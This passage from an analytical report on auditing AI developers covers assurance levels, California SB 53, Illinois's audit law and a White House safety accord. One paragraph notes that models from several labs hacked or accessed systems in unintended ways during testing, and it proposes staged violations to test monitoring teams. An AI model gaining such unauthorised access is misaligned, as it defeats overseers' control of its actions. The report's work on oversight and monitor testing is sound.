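If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable. An auditor who has seen a list of the company's internal studies can also tell readers if the company withheld one, so the company would find it harder to benefit from their doubt about whether it has measured its results.

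Readers also need to see what the auditor found. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" option in which the company says only that a review took place. Almost any company that can afford a reviewer could say this, however badly the review went, so the statement would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Government reviews can have the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews advanced AI systems. While the framework remains confidential, outsiders can't know what it means for a model to have been reviewed.

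### How deep an audit has to go

Independent audits can justify very different levels of confidence. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of leading AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; tests of one system and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
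| 2, moderate | Months; internal records and interviews across the company | Careless practice, favourable test results picked from many | Problems in areas outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
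| 4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered the third very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may benefit from more auditing. Their description of what each level can't do is especially useful because acknowledging those limits goes against that possible interest.

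The recommended minimum level of audit can't reliably verify claims about practice, according to those who recommend it. At the first level, an auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At the second, the auditor could confirm, for example, that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model, but this wouldn't show whether they followed it for other models.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. An accurate finding about that system can still mislead people about the company. The Washington Post's test of Sora is a small example, since the version for software developers lacked the visible watermark that ordinary users saw. An auditor should first list everything the company runs, including internal models and versions for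 particular customers, and then decide what to examine.

A compliance review is narrower and checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published such a framework, according to Homewood and colleagues, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of theirs. If a developer promises "rigorous testing before release" in its framework, the reviewer could turn this into a list of specific controls, such as a named manager approving the test results before each release, and then check every release against the list.

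In the minimalist version of this review proposed by Homewood and colleagues, the reviewer looks only at structural information, such as organisation charts and public documents. This information shows how a company intends to govern itself, so the review checks only a policy claim. Their most comprehensive version adds internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems, and the company publishes a summary. Even this version can't show that the framework is strict enough, because a company can comply fully with weak rules.

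### Penalties for false statements

A legal penalty can make an unchecked report more informative by discouraging companies that broke their promises from claiming that they kept them. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies this idea to safety. It requires large developers of the most advanced models (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It also prohibits them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

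The word "misleading" could cover some selective disclosure. For example, a developer might report that it completed every test in its framework but not mention that it tested an earlier version of the model. The statement may be literally true, but the state could argue that it misleads readers about the released model. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

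The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If that company thought it had a 5% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty for a false statement would be $50,000. It would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

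The law also makes the state more likely to learn that a published account of safety testing is false. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. Companies that redact their published documents must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the redacted material for five years.

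SB 53 would not have covered most of Partnership on AI's case studies. Its ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a wrong figure for image labels, though other laws against deceiving customers might. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be penalised for breaking their own rules. Their frameworks must describe their approach to ten subjects, but their lawyers may prefer rules that are hard to break.

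California does not require audits of these frameworks. An earlier version of the bill would have required them, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the approach that became law lets companies design and disclose their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims, and conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for assessing them. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on a newly proposed bill that would place outside safety auditors in those companies.

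Illinois has gone further. Its governor signed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the final law omitted it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

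The Illinois audit has several features of a good check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) gave the auditor access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and barred payment that depended on the result. The auditor's report had to describe serious departures from the rules, the evidence examined and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor had to sign it. The developer then had 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The same section banned false statements about compliance, so the auditor would have to consider whether the developer's account of its compliance was true.

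But under that text the developer still chose and paid the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. The audit was meant to establish whether the developer had "substantially complied", and a company with many small failures might still have met that standard. The penalties for repeat offenders are a little heavier than California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

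### Auditors under the White House accord

The voluntary White House accord will bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois does. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company operates controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor assesses them independently, and a board committee receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems get fixed.

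The companies have since agreed to dates. Stan lists three steps for 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. A company could use the month to get the auditor's advice on the standards. This might improve them, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped to write. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. The standards are also internal, so a company could set undemanding ones, meet them and get a favourable audit.

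Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the board committee. Neither the accord as Mascellino describes it nor the new timetable commits the companies to publishing those findings. An honest private audit could still make a company safer, because directors would hear about problems that managers might have played down. But the public would learn only that the company had hired an auditor. The companies could fill much of this gap by publishing the auditor's name, its terms of engagement, who can dismiss it, what it examined and how many failures it found.

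One of the accord's commitments is specific enough to test. Companies should make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have done during testing. If this happens once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor who reads 300 random records has about a 3% chance of seeing an example. Instead, the auditor could stage 59 harmless violations without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught all 59, it would probably miss fewer than 5% of violations like those. It might still miss kinds the auditor hadn't thought of.

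### Secrecy, cost and companies that leave

Companies reasonably worry that outside reviewers will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone from Amazon Web Services identified a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. An AI developer has even more to lose if someone steals a model.

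This is a good reason to control what the auditor can take away, but a much weaker reason to keep auditors out. An auditor can read sensitive records in a guarded room, on a computer that records every file it opens, and leave with only the totals. Publishing "We found three failures in 59 cases" would help a thief or a competitor very little. Some results, such as the details of an unrepaired weakness, will be harder to publish safely, and a framework could let the company delay publishing those until it has fixed the problem.

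Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues' cheapest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 10% to 20% for a start-up with $3 million. But a small company that makes AI avatars doesn't need an investigation into catastrophic risk. Checking 59 moderation decisions at two hours each would take one person about three weeks.

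A framework could reduce the cost further by checking only some small signatories each year. If 25 of them each paid $5,000, the framework would have $125,000 to check five. It should pick the five at random after the reporting period, so that all 25 have to keep good records. Readers would know less about the 20 it didn't check, but each of those would have written its report knowing it had a one-in-five chance of being checked.

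Some companies will refuse to join a framework with checks, as platforms' retreat from the EU disinformation code suggests. Suppose 20 companies would sign without checks. Twelve would keep their promises, and the other eight would leave if checks began. Readers would then have fewer reports but could trust them much more. However, the eight might also stop the things they had been doing, and other companies could no longer learn from their experience. Code of conduct discussions and technical advice don't depend on verification, so a framework could keep those companies as participants and reserve "signatory" for companies that accept checks.

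A two-level scheme would need clear labels. Otherwise, a participant could publish an unchecked case study with the framework's logo on it, and many readers would assume somebody had verified it. Companies should also have to list the commitments they have dropped, so that none can quietly improve its score by dropping the ones it was failing to meet.

The objection that audits become routine is probably the hardest to answer. Companies learn what auditors ask for, auditors reuse last year's questions, and eventually both sides put more effort into the paperwork than into the safeguards. Fixed questions make this worse, though they also prevent a company from choosing its own. The best compromise may be to keep a core set of questions so that results can be compared, and let the auditor add others without notice.

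Later failures can show whether the audits still work. Anthropic discovered that its screening for dangerous uses had a gap lasting eleven months. An auditor would not have found the gap by asking whether the company had such screening, because the truthful answer was yes throughout, but might have found it within weeks by sending test requests through the live system every month. After any serious incident, the framework's operators could publish whether the last audit had covered the failed safeguard and, if so, why the auditor missed the problem. A different auditor should answer that question, since the original one would be assessing its own work.
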